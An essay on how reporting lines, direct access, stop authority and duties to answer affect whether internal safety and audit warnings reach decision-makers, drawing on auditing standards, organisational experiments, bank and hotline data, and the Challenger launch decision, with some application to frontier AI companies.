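# Reporting lines for internal safety and audit warnings in government programmes and AI companies

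## What a reporting line is and where a warning can fail

An internal warning is a statement by someone inside an organisation, or working for it, that a programme is riskier than its managers assume. Engineers, testers, auditors and lawyers give such warnings in government programmes, from spacecraft to benefit systems, and at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these warnings change a decision, while others have no effect and later prove correct. For example, engineers objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but managers launched it and seven people died. One explanation for such failures, which organisation theorists and the auditing profession have worked on for decades, concerns the reporting line. A reporting line connects a person to the superior or body that receives their findings and decides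 their pay, appraisal and dismissal.

Often all four ties are to the same person. For example, a tester who checks a new benefits system before it goes live may send her findings to the programme director, who also writes her appraisal, sets her bonus and can dismiss her. Her organisation can reduce this dependence or strengthen her position in several ways. It can give her dual reporting, so that she answers both to the organisation's head and to a second body, such as a board committee or a legislature. It can give her direct access, which is the right to put a warning to the final decision-maker without the consent of the managers in between. It can give her stop authority, which is the power to prevent the system from going live until somebody has resolved her concern. Or it can leave her powers unchanged and impose a duty to answer, so that a decision-maker who rejects a warning must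 say so and give reasons in a record that others can see. She may well have one of these without the others. With direct access alone, she can warn the minister, but the minister can still go ahead.

### Reviewers, auditors and whistleblowers

The tester does safety review: she examines one system and judges whether it is safe enough for its purpose. An internal auditor works one step further back and asks whether the organisation's way of finding and controlling its risks deserves any trust. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explained the difference by what a company's board hears. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells it how far to believe the chief risk officer, whose method may have a flaw. (People who write about AI often use "internal audit" for any check that a company's own staff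 carry out. Schuett keeps the term for the team that reports to the board.)

A whistleblower usually has no such assignment and reports danger or misconduct outside the ordinary line, to a board, a regulator or a newspaper. When a manager takes offence, a whistleblower often cannot point to a job description as a reviewer can, which is one reason whistleblowing law deals largely with retaliation. The same person can move between the two roles, as when the tester takes her report to a member of parliament after her director shelves it.

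The official roles are usually described using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditing profession's international body, revised in 2020. In the IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, the first line consists of the people who deliver the product or service and manage its risks. The second line, which includes compliance officers and security teams, provides expertise on risk and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the governing body whether the arrangements for managing risk work. A chief risk officer may gain some independence by reporting straight to the board, but the IIA still counts that officer as part of management, because setting risk limits and policies is management's work. The argument for a separate third line starts with the weakness of boards, whose outside members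 work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett notes that executives may tell them what they want to hear. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposes the same division for AI companies, where it is not always clear who is responsible for managing risk.

Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the head of internal audit, the third line, reports to the board on the substance of the work. The board authorises that person's appointment and removal, approves the budget and holds meetings without executives present. For administrative matters, the recommended superior is the chief executive. According to an earlier edition, which the IIA reprints in *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, the auditor needs direct and unrestricted access to the board, and dual reporting is a way to get it.

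This model arrangement still has gaps. It gives the board power over dismissal, but on pay and appraisal the board only gives "input" to senior management, which largely keeps its control over both. Where an organisation has no governing body, the IIA's definition of a board includes the head of the organisation and senior management. The standards apply in every sector, as ECIIA, the European confederation of audit institutes, stresses in its advice to public bodies. In an agency with no board above its chief, the auditor may therefore answer only to management.

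### The steps from noticing to acting

A warning makes a difference only if someone notices the danger and reports it, the managers in between relay the report, and the decision-maker understands it, answers it and acts on it. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, looked for the practices that make it hard for organisations to see warning signals and to deal with them. The reporting line affects both, and different features of it matter at different steps.

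Noticing a fault depends mostly on access to records and people. A reviewer who sees only the documents programme managers choose to send will find only the faults in those documents, so the IIA treats restrictions on access as interference with an audit.

Whether she then reports what she has found depends on pay, appraisal and dismissal. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of power-seeking, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The pressure can also be less open. Stockfisch argued in a RAND Corporation report on American defence management that managers could not get better information until they explicitly recognised the link between its quality and the incentives to produce it. In its own profession, the IIA warns against pay arrangements such as basing an auditor's appraisal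 mainly on the views of the managers under review.

At the relaying step, the number of levels matters. *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, by the economist Downs (1964), argues that officials inevitably distort what they pass upward, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level, giving the people at the top a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already thought. Downs reasoned from self-interest, since officials depend on their superiors for promotion, and offered the claim as a hypothesis, without measurements. He was writing mainly about public bodies, but his definition of an official also covers any employee of a large company whose own output has no market price, which would seem to include a safety reviewer at an AI company. Information can also be lost without self-interest. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* describes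 how key details drop out when a team summarises for a manager, who then summarises for a vice-president.

A complete message can still fail at the next step, understanding. In her book on the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, explains in its note on the book that people interpret a potential warning as consistent with what they already believe, when it should have been a reason to drop the belief. Direct access helps because the decision-maker can question the expert, whereas with three managers between them, every clarification has to pass through people who do not know the answer.

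A decision-maker who has understood a warning can also do nothing about it, which a duty to answer is meant to prevent. The IIA partly addresses this problem. If the head of audit thinks that management has accepted too much risk and senior management does not resolve the matter, it must go to the board. The IIA also advises auditors to record management's reason for rejecting a recommendation, the name of the person who accepted the risk, and the date. But this advice is only guidance, the auditor keeps the record, and nothing obliges the manager to write a reasoned reply.

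Stop authority affects the last step, action. The IIA does not give auditors this authority and expressly says that resolving the risk is not their job. Researchers use the term "deaf effect" for a decision-maker's failure to act on bad news that was delivered and understood. This failure can result from ordinary calculation as well as from a defect of character.

### Four managers and a second route

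Suppose a warning has to pass through four levels of management, and each level passes it on intact with probability 0.8, an invented figure that doesn't assume any manager is especially bad at the job. The warning reaches the top intact with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, so more than half of all warnings are lost or softened. Hierarchies can be longer than that. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, which examined dual hierarchies as one remedy, simulated organisations with three to eleven levels. If a warning had to pass through eleven levels with the same probability at each, it would reach the top intact less than one time in ten.

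If the organisation adds a direct route to the top that also works with probability 0.8, independently of the chain, the warning fails only if both routes fail. The probability of that is 0.59 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the warning gets through with probability 0.88. Downs reached the same conclusion without numbers. He argued that people at the top need duplicate channels and ways round the middle levels to check how much the official channel distorts, even though such arrangements look inefficient.

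The calculation holds only if the two routes are independent. Suppose that one of the four managers decides the pay and appraisal of the reviewer on the direct route, and that she keeps quiet whenever this manager would hold a warning back. In a fifth of cases, the warning then arrives by neither route. In the other four-fifths, it gets past the remaining three managers with probability 0.51 and the direct route still works with probability 0.8, so at least one route delivers it with probability 0.90. Overall, the warning arrives with probability 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, and the direct route adds 31 percentage points instead of 47.

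Adding more reporting routes does not help if they all depend on the same boss, because the chance that a warning gets through can't exceed the chance that he lets it pass. If he has staked his career on the launch date and lets through only half of the warnings that threaten it, such a warning has at most a 0.5 chance of getting through, however many hotlines and review panels report to him. In an everyday example from the IIA, a head of audit who reports administratively to the chief financial officer has to audit the treasury department, which also reports to the chief financial officer.

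Giving everyone direct access to the top also has limits. In a model by the economist Jehiel, direct communication can lose messages, with a probability that depends on how many units take part. If ten thousand officials can write directly to a minister, their messages will probably go unread.

### Heard, believed and overruled

Even when a warning reaches the top, it may not settle whether a launch is dangerous. Suppose 1% of a programme's launches are dangerous, meaning they will end in disaster unless someone stops them. A reviewer warns before 80% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the safe ones. In 1,000 launches, she warns about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 8 of her 107 warnings are right, so a launch she warns about has about a 7.5% chance of being dangerous.

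Suppose a delay causes a loss of 1, a disaster causes a loss of 20, and a delay removes the danger. With a 0.075 chance of disaster after a warning, going ahead causes an average loss of 0.075 × 20 = 1.5, while stopping causes a loss of 1. Someone who bears the whole loss should therefore stop, as they should whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

Suppose the decision instead belongs to a manager who bears the full loss from a delay, because it wrecks this year's targets, but only half the loss from a disaster, because the rest falls on the public or his successor. For him, a disaster is a loss of 10, going ahead is an average loss of 0.75, and stopping is still a loss of 1, so his threshold for stopping is a 10% chance of disaster. Judged by his own losses, he should proceed, even though he has heard the warning, believes the reviewer's figures and reasons correctly. He and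 the reviewer can agree on every fact and still disagree about the launch because he bears only part of the loss from a disaster.

Relaying or understanding warnings better would not change this. The manager's threshold depends on how his share of the loss compares with his share of the delay, and if he bore half of both, it would return to 5%. Apart from what outsiders learn from it, a duty to answer may help because it puts his name and reasons on record. He will then find it harder to leave the loss with other people, so his share of it rises.

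Stop authority gives the launch decision to someone who weighs disaster and delay differently, and that person can be too cautious. A reviewer who would take all the blame for a disaster but bear only a tenth of the harm from delay would stop any launch with more than a 0.5% chance of disaster. The average launch has a 1% chance, so she would stop it even if nobody had raised a warning.

### Why obedience is the wrong test

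An effective warning changes the decision when the danger is real. A spacecraft can return safely with a dangerous fault on board, so a good outcome does not prove the engineer wrong. Measuring how often managers follow the reviewer's advice would be simpler, but it would ignore half of the ways to fail. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) presents a theory of organisational reliability that covers both of what statisticians call type I and type II errors. For a launch decision, these are going ahead when one should have stopped, and stopping when one should have gone ahead.

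With the numbers above, obeying every warning over 1,000 launches leads to a loss of 107 from delays and 40 from the two disasters the reviewer missed. The total is 147, compared with 200 if the organisation ignores her. This advantage disappears if she warns before more than about 15% of safe launches. At 20%, she would give 206 warnings and the total loss would be 246, so the organisation would do better without a reviewer.

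Automatic obedience also tends to raise the rate of false warnings. A reviewer who knows that her warning alone will halt the programme, and that she will be blamed for any danger she lets through, has a strong incentive to warn over smaller and smaller doubts. Adding reviewers also raises the rate, even if each stays as careful as before. If four reviewers can each halt a launch, and each independently warns in 10% of safe cases, together they will stop 34% of safe launches. Managers will probably then start looking for ways to bypass the reviewers, which would bypass correct warnings as well as false ones.

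So nobody can judge a reporting line by counting the warnings that managers overruled. A manager with perfect foresight would have overruled 99 of the 107, and one who overruled 100 could have let through anywhere from one to all eight of the dangerous launches.

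## What experiments and company data show about silence, deafness and reporting lines

Some of the reluctance to report danger exists even when no boss has threatened anyone. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back a message simply because it is bad news. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* lists the other explanations they tried to exclude: the recipient's past treatment of the messenger, the two people's roles, the messenger's own connection to the news, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Their design removed nearly everything that makes up a reporting line, which limits what it can explain about a workplace but also suggests that reforming reporting lines won't completely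 solve the problem.

The effect also appeared among people who would never meet the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left apparently lost postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the cards with favourable messages than with unfavourable ones, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. A later experiment with 309 participants, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, compared good and bad news delivered face to face, by text message and by email. The channel did not affect the reluctance. It seemed to come more from a private fear of distressing the recipient than from a wish to protect the messenger's image.

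People also tell bad news more readily to uninvolved third parties than to the person it concerns. A tester may therefore find it easier to tell an auditor than the programme director that the programme is in trouble, which is a reason to have a second reporting route even if the director would never punish her.

### What employees keep from their bosses

In a workplace, the recipient also has power over the messenger. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had or had not raised with their superiors. They recruited the interviewees, who worked in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising, from part-time MBA classes. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, 34 of the 40 had at least once kept an important concern to themselves because they felt they could not raise it,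 and about half were usually comfortable raising concerns. They most often withheld concerns about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5% mentioned.

The forty people interviewed were ambitious business students, a poor sample of engineers or civil servants, and "at least once" is a low threshold. The interviews also relied on memory and had no comparison group, so they can't show that a different reporting line would have made anyone speak up. More usefully, the third most common reason interviewees gave for silence was the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's 2015 notice on the research. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence.

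Fear and futility need different remedies. Protection from dismissal does little to encourage an engineer to speak up if she expects her manager to ignore her. A duty to answer might do more, because she would know that somebody had to read her warning and reply. If so, the duty would increase both the number of warnings and the chance that each one has an effect.

Auditors, whose job is to report problems, come under pressure too. FM magazine's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015) describes a survey by the IIA's research foundation of 494 chief audit executives, the heads of internal audit teams. More than half of the North American respondents said they had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been directed not to audit high-risk areas. Some were told they would lose their jobs, while others reported subtler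 pressure such as budget cuts. These are the auditors' own accounts, and they do not show how often the pressure succeeds.

### Why managers turn a deaf ear

Information technology projects often continue long after someone has reported that they are failing. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, tested one possible reason, the decision-maker's reluctance to hear bad news. In a role-playing experiment, participants acted as a decision-maker who receives a bad report about a project. Those who considered the report relevant were willing to cut the project back or stop it. Whether they considered it relevant depended largely on the credibility and gender of the person reporting. A workshop version, *The Deaf Effect Response to Whistle-Blowing in Information Systems Projects* (2006), names credibility and the salience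 of the message as the key factors, so the finding on credibility is safer than the one on gender.

The experiment probably understates how readily managers ignore warnings, because a real manager who cancels a project may lose his reputation, his budget and his next job, while a participant in a role play loses nothing. Its advantage is that every participant received the warning, so a lost memo or a timid middle manager cannot explain a decision to carry on.

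*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) found that the reporter influences decision-makers through two judgements they make: whether the message is relevant, and how risky the project is. Men in the study perceived less risk, accepted more of it and were more likely to ignore the report. Cuellar's dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), found that decision-makers tend to dismiss bad news as irrelevant when they doubt the reporter's credibility and think failure unlikely. This tendency was stronger when they overestimated their control or saw the organisation as highly politicised.

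The managers in these experiments discount the warning itself, whereas the manager in the earlier example, who bears only half the loss from a disaster, believes the warning but proceeds because of his own incentives. Giving the reviewer more credibility, through rank or a good record, would help with managers who discount warnings but would do nothing about those incentives. A real programme director may well discount warnings and also have an incentive to proceed, which makes it hard to tell from the outside which remedy he needs.

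Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) argued in *Collaborative partner or opponent* that decision-makers are more likely to heed a warning from someone they regard as a collaborative partner, and more likely to show the deaf effect towards someone they regard as an opponent. If they are right, the features that protect a reviewer from a programme manager, such as a separate boss and a right to go over his head, may also make him less likely to heed her warnings, because they give him good reason to see her as an opponent. But a reviewer who works hard at being a partner may stop delivering unwelcome findings.

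When a manager ignores a warning, the internal auditor's response also affects how the two deal with each other afterwards. In *Partners or opponents*, Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019) identified three categories of response, two of which corresponded to the roles of inspector and consultant. In a programme that lasts years, this effect on the relationship may matter more than how the manager receives any one report, but a single role-playing exercise can't capture it.

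Anonymity is a common way to protect people who report problems, but it can also make them less credible. *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) found that heads of internal audit considered anonymous reports significantly less credible than signed ones. They also rated allegations that someone had exploited a substantial weakness in the company's controls as less credible, but assigned more resources to investigating them. People whose job is to check allegations seem to treat doubtful ones differently from project managers who want to finish their projects.

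### Auditors who softened their findings for the board

If managers threaten auditors and ignore their findings, it seems natural to send the findings to the board instead. The IIA's standards and the three lines model both rest partly on this reasoning. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) noted in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* that nobody had systematically tested whether reporting to the board worked, and ran an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors.

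The auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a company. The researchers varied the level of risk and whether the auditors reported to management or directly to the audit committee, the board members who oversee a company's accounts and controls. They also tested decomposition, in which auditors break the fraud assessment into parts before reaching an overall view. A survey supplemented the experiment.

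Auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk directly to the audit committee than when they had to report it to management, and this led them to lower the fraud risk ratings they gave the committee. This is the reverse of what the advice assumes. Decomposition also failed to produce the benefits the researchers expected. Norman and colleagues concluded that the audit committee can create conflicts of interest and threaten auditors' independence.

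A head of audit may fear the board committee that is supposed to protect her from management because it can also end her career. She may know its members less well than she knows the managers, and a false alarm in front of them could be more embarrassing. She may also fear how managers will react, because a high rating sent straight to the committee exposes them before they have had a chance to fix the problem, and they still largely decide her pay. Norman and colleagues point to the committee itself as the source of the fear, but in a real company she could have both fears.

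The experiment measured what auditors were willing to say, but the outcome also depends on what the recipient does, so it does not show that auditors should report to management. Suppose, with invented figures, that auditors give a frank rating to management in 90% of high-risk cases and to the committee in 70%, and that management acts on 40% of frank ratings and the committee on 80%. Frank ratings then lead to action in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of high-risk cases through management and 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% through the committee. At these rates of frankness, the committee route is better if the committee is at least about 1.3 times as likely to act as management. It could easily be in cases of fraud, since the managers may be the ones committing it.

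Another limit is that the auditors judged a written case and had no actual job at risk. Fraud also implies that somebody is guilty, whereas an engineer who reports a weak seal accuses no one of a crime, at least at first. She may therefore perceive a smaller threat, but the experiment did not measure this. The result still casts doubt on the common assumption that a warning becomes safer to give as soon as it goes to a higher body.

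Other results are mixed. In one experiment, internal auditors classified flaws in a company's financial controls. When management rather than the audit committee had the main influence over the audit team, they were somewhat less likely to call a flaw in a particular process a "material weakness", the most serious category. This supports the conventional advice. An Australian study examined whether certified internal auditors would report a breakdown in risk procedures to the audit committee. Heavy involvement in the company's risk management affected their willingness to report, but a strong relationship with the committee did not appear to.

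The first two results may differ because who controls the auditor and who hears the finding have separate effects. The committee did better in the experiment on control flaws, which varied who had influence over the audit team, and worse in the experiment by Norman and colleagues, which varied who received the assessment. The two experiments also used different tasks, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, boards should hold the power to dismiss auditors and also make it safer for auditors to bring them bad news. For instance, they could hear tentative findings before the auditor has to commit to a rating.

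An internal auditor's next job can affect her objectivity as much as her present boss does. Some companies use internal audit as a management training ground, hiring or moving people into the department for relatively short periods to train them for management (Chacko, 2020, *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*). External auditors regard internal auditors on such a rotation as less objective and rely less on their work. An auditor who hopes to join the finance department next year has a reason not to upset its director, even if she reports directly to the board.

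### Banks with strong risk offices

Experiments can isolate a cause, but only in invented situations. Company records cover decisions with real money at stake, though researchers cannot choose each company's reporting line.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used hand-collected data to score the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, on how strong and independent their risk offices were. Banks that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In a 2012 version covering 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli also reported that banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer non-performing loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score was followed by lower tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses, and a higher return on assets.

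The higher return at banks with strong risk offices suggests that safety did not reduce their profits, at least over a period that included a severe crisis. This is evidence against the worry that powerful reviewers avoid disasters only by stopping everything.

The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, without the first causing the second. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks, such as a conservative tradition. They also controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, and tried to account for the possible effect of a bank's earlier risks on its later controls.

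Another change at the bank could still explain the result. A new, cautious chief executive might promote the risk officer in March and start selling the worst loans in June. The index would then rise before the risk fell, even if the risk officer had no influence on the sale. Comparing the bank with itself doesn't rule this out, because the change happened inside the bank. The figures do make it harder to believe that independent risk offices have no effect. But the index combines several features of the risk office, so the figures can't show which of them matter, or how much of the difference comes from the head's reporting line.

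### Hotlines, lawsuits and a possible illusion

Hotlines give employees a route around their immediate boss. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. They measured how actively each firm used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how thoroughly management reviewed them. Firms with more active use tended to have fewer material lawsuits against them and smaller settlements. NAVEX (2022), drawing on a 2018 working paper, reports that these firms had 6.9% fewer material lawsuits over three years than similar companies with lower use. NAVEX sells hotline systems and supplied the data, so the analysis is worth replicating with data from another source.

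Stubben and Welch (2018), summarising their work in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, wrote that more reports about theft, harassment or financial manipulation do not necessarily mean that a firm has more problems, and may mean that management is trying to deal with problems early. A quiet hotline can likewise mislead boards, because it may mean either that the company is healthy or that employees have stopped bothering to report problems.

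Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes the same researchers as reporting that firms with weaker governance and internal controls use their hotlines less, as do fast-growing firms and firms that show signs of manipulating their earnings. Such firms might attract more lawsuits for other reasons, so the link between hotline use and lawsuits may not be causal.

An example with invented figures shows how large this illusion could be. Of 500 well-governed firms, 400 use their hotline actively, and of 500 badly governed firms, 200 do. In a given period, 9% of the well-governed firms and 11% of the badly governed ones face a lawsuit, and the hotline has no effect. The 600 active users then face 36 + 22 = 58 lawsuits, a rate of 9.7%, and the other 400 firms face 9 + 33 = 42, a rate of 10.5%. The active users' lawsuit rate is about 8% lower, a larger difference than NAVEX advertises, only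 because more of them are well governed.

Comparing similar companies removes the part of this illusion that comes from measured differences in governance, but not the part that comes from unmeasured differences, such as whether the chief executive loses his temper at bad news. The result also mainly concerns misconduct, where the facts are often simple once someone reports them. Counts of lawsuits can't show whether a hotline helps with a technical danger about which even experts may disagree.

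### The cost of going over the boss's head

So far, bypassing managers seems to help, though how much is uncertain. In *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (2004), Friebel and Raith argued that it also has a drawback, because managers choose and train their own subordinates. They argued that a chain of command can therefore be worth having even if the people at the top have plenty of time to read messages.

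In their model, the head of a firm appoints a manager, who recruits and trains a worker. The manager and the worker may each be good or bad at the job, and a good worker would also make a good manager. Wages are fixed, and the manager earns more than the worker, so he wants to keep his position. After a first round of production, the head sees whether the unit has succeeded. If the worker is good and the manager is bad, the worker tries to prove this to the head, and her message gets through with probability φ, which is 0 under a strict chain of command and 1 under completely open communication. If the message arrives, the head dismisses the manager and promotes the worker. If no message arrives, the head keeps the manager after a success and replaces him after a failure.

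If a bad manager has a good worker, he keeps his job only if the unit succeeds, which has probability q<sub>bg</sub>, and the worker's message fails to get through. The chance of both is (1 − φ) × q<sub>bg</sub>. With a bad worker, he keeps his job with probability q<sub>bb</sub>, the chance that the unit succeeds when both are bad. He is therefore safer choosing a bad worker whenever φ is greater than 1 − q<sub>bb</sub>/q<sub>bg</sub>.

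This example uses invented values again, with q<sub>bg</sub> at 0.4 and q<sub>bb</sub> at 0.2. Under a strict chain of command, a bad manager has a 40% chance of keeping his job with a good worker and 20% with a bad one, so he looks for a good one. If three-quarters of messages get through, his chance with a good worker falls to 10%, while his chance with a bad one stays at 20%. He starts to prefer a bad worker once more than half of messages get through (φ = 0.5).

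The manager's choice of worker also depends on effort and supervision. Friebel and Raith write his cost as k<sub>0</sub>α² + k<sub>1</sub>(1 − α)², where α is the probability that the worker turns out to be good. The first term is the effort of finding and training a good worker. The second is the trouble of getting a weak candidate past the head, and k<sub>1</sub> is larger the more closely she checks his hiring. If she does not check at all, a bad manager under completely open communication will certainly choose a bad worker. The head then receives no message, even though the channel is open, because a bad worker has nothing favourable to prove.

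In that situation a strict chain of command earns the firm more than complete openness, if the future counts for no more than the present and openness has no other benefit. In other situations, full openness, a strict chain or something in between can be best. In the model, the best level of openness is higher when the head supervises hiring more closely and when the manager has less pay to lose.

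The proviso about other benefits matters most here. In the model, the worker reports that her boss is worse at his job than she is. A report of a dangerous fault in a spacecraft belongs among the "other benefits", and as these grow, the best degree of openness rises. The model therefore implies that an organisation facing rare and terrible losses should be more open than one that doesn't face them. But it assumes that these benefits don't depend on who works in the unit, so it overstates them if frightened managers hire weaker engineers and fewer people can spot the fault.

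Several of the model's assumptions fit these findings badly. The worker in the model always sends her message, since she has nothing to lose and may gain a promotion. But Milliken and colleagues found that employees' most common unspoken concern was the competence of colleagues and supervisors. The head in the model always believes the worker's proof and acts on it, whereas in the deaf-effect experiments the response to a warning depended a good deal on the reporter's credibility. Friebel and Raith also cite a 1979 survey of formal complaint procedures, which found that higher levels almost always upheld the manager's decision. These differences make the real value of φ lower than its official value, so the manager has less to fear from an open-door policy, and the organisation less to gain, than the model implies.

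The argument depends on managers hiring worse people when employees can bypass them, but the evidence for this is also indirect. Friebel and Raith cite management textbooks on the resentment of bypassed managers, and a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% used upward appraisals, where employees rate their bosses. This shows that organisations are wary of such schemes, but not how managers' hiring changes in response. Pay matters too, because bosses whose pay depends on their unit's performance prefer to keep good employees, as Friebel (2025) explains in the summary of a later paper, *Talent Management*.

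The assumption that matters most for safety reviewers and auditors is that a worker can take her manager's job. Friebel and Raith expect firms to restrict communication less for specialist staff than for people in line for their superior's post. A programme manager has no reason to recruit badly because of a safety reviewer whom he did not hire and who will never run the programme, although her report may still get him dismissed. Using safety review as a training ground for managers would weaken this advantage, because reviewers would then be candidates for managers' jobs.

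An organisation can also reduce the manager's fear directly. In the model, the firm offers him severance equal to the pay he would lose, but only if the head dismisses him after his unit has succeeded. This removes his reason to prefer a bad worker, and open communication becomes the better policy as long as the pay gap is small enough for the firm to afford the severance. Proposals to protect people who give warnings rarely include compensation for the manager they bypass, but by this argument it might be worth the money.

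## NASA: Challenger, Columbia and the attempt to separate safety from the launch schedule

NASA, the US space agency, lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and fourteen astronauts died. Before each loss, engineers had worried about the part of the vehicle that failed and asked for action that might have saved the crew. Investigators later questioned nearly everyone involved, so we can trace both warnings from person to person. Both inquiries also recommended new reporting lines, so NASA is one of the few organisations to have tried this remedy twice.

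### The evening of 27 January 1986

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Launch approval passed through four levels. Contractors (Level IV) certified their hardware to NASA's project managers (Level III), who included Lawrence Mulloy, head of the booster project at Marshall. The project managers certified it to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Texas (Level II), who certified it to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator at headquarters (Level I).

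The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the day before the launch almost hour by hour. In the afternoon, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C), far below that of any earlier flight. One of them telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald told him to involve Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, because he wanted an engineering decision rather than a programme management one.

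At 8.45 that evening, a conference call connected Utah, Marshall and the launch site. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on Thiokol's seal task force, argued that cold would harden the rubber, so the first O-ring would take longer to seal the joint after ignition. He compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the first ring sealed too late, the second might no longer be able to seal. His main evidence came from the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). He had inspected the joints afterwards and found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Lund presented the conclusion that the shuttle should not launch below 53°F.

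This evidence had a weakness, because gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. He and a colleague had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since October. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

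Hardy's second remark in effect gave Thiokol stop authority, since the shuttle would not launch while the company objected. Thiokol then asked to leave the call for five minutes and was gone for thirty. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and at about eleven o'clock Thiokol recommended launching.

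Lund later said that his company had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. The evidence was too thin to prove either case, so the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof. Under the usual rule, the engineers' doubts would have been enough to stop the launch.

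The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied having told the company to reconsider. Even if both were right, the people who could stop the launch worked for a supplier whose customer had just objected strongly to their advice.

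### Who heard the warning and who did not

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss at Marshall, was next in the launch chain and reported to Aldrich. Reinartz's deputy had understood an earlier call that evening as advice to delay and had suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz had understood it only as a set of questions to look into, and he told the Commission that the decision not to take the matter to Level II was his.

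At about 11.30 p.m., Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich. They discussed rough seas, which might cause NASA to lose the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the seals a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. McDonald, who had still been arguing for a delay a few minutes earlier, brought Thiokol's faxed approval to the office and overheard part of the call.

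William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned of Thiokol's concern at about seven that evening. At five the next morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told him that the matter was settled and showed him the fax. Lucas told neither Aldrich nor Moore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he explained that the "reporting chain" did not require him to. He was right about the chain, because Reinartz answered to Aldrich for the shuttle programme and kept Lucas informed as head of the centre. The most senior person who had heard the warning therefore had no formal part in the launch decision.

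Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. The Commission's chairman later asked Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections before the launch, and all four said no.

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. This is probably right, but the officials who said so were speaking after seven people had died. If Aldrich had heard of the dispute that night, he would also have heard Mulloy's counterarguments and seen Thiokol's signed approval. The best reason to think he would have decided differently is that he was less committed to the seals than Mulloy, who had already overridden a formal restriction on them six times.

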